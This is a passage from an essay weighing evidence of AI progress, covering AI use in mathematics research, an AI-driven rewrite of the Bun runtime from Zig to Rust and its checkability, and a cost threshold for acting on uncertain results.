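People may also fail to notice that a missing ability is improving. In a forum debate from about the start of 2025, one participant imagined that AI's capacity for original ideas had risen over several models from four standard deviations below the human average to one below. Observers would have seen no important new ideas and might have concluded that nothing was improving. The example is a fair warning against relying only on visible breakthroughs, but the same argument can become an excuse that no evidence could refute. A test with problems easier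 than real research would show whether such hidden progress exists.

AI has become an ordinary tool for mathematicians. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI was changing how people do mathematics even by solving easy problems. AI may therefore speed up research on the missing pieces even if its own proofs are hard to follow.

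### The rewrite of Bun

Unsupervised software engineering is a goal in another field where computers can check much of the work. A system that reached it would decide what to build, build it and keep it running, with nobody reviewing its decisions. In July 2026, an AI rewrite moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. This result is relevant to the building part of the goal.

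The old program shows what a rewrite should do, so one can test the rewrite by giving both programs the same input and comparing the results. Rust provides a second check, since its compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's would allow, except in code that programmers mark as unsafe. The amount of unsafe code therefore matters. A literal copy of the old program would probably contain a lot of it and benefit less from the change of language.

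An unsupervised engineer would often use this mechanism of writing code and revising it until the checks pass. But it can't find faults the checks don't cover. If a rewrite introduces 10,000 faults and the checks catch 99% of them, 100 remain for users to find. This limit depends on the particular set of checks, so a system that wrote better tests could catch more faults.

Redwood Research had already reported that AI was much better at large software tasks when the results were easy to check, and the rewrite fits that account well. But the same account implies slower progress on a new product with no old program to copy, so the rewrite is weak evidence that all software engineering will soon be automated.

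Finding out whether the other pieces are shrinking would require following the new code after its release. Programmers have told Tao that AI can produce a first version of a tool, but that making it work with everything else takes continuing effort. People who did not write the code may also lack the skills to maintain it. A useful trial would be to give the system a year of bug reports and feature requests and record how often a person had to step in.

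### When the answers conflict

For mathematics, the questions about mechanism, ceiling and transfer within the field have favorable answers, while the question about missing pieces has a mixed one. How much that matters depends on what someone wants from mathematics. An engineer who only needs to know whether a statement is true can use a proof that no one understands, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true gains little until somebody explains the proof, and could reasonably give most weight to the question about missing pieces.

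A ceiling can also conflict with the other answers. Yitang Zhang's work on gaps between primes was a major advance, even though the parity problem is an obstacle to proving the twin prime conjecture with sieves. Someone with a single goal and a deadline should give such a limit a lot of weight. A funder who supports a whole field can give it less, and may also ignore the lack of a stated route, as Stanley and Lehman do.

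Sometimes outsiders can't answer a question. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October manuscripts or published the prompts, and the proof about Yang–Mills theory is still private. The proof's existence may be a reason to take notice, but outsiders can't tell what mechanism produced it or whether others could reuse any part of it.

People who agree on every answer may still act differently because they face different costs. If a false alarm costs F and a missed stepping stone costs M, it pays to act once the probability that the result is a real step exceeds

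F / (F + M).

If a false alarm is as bad as missing a real step, it makes sense to act on a result when the probability that it is a step toward the goal is above 50%. If missing a step would be 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 5%. A safety planner and an investor might both put the probability at 20%, and the planner could reasonably prepare while the investor waits.
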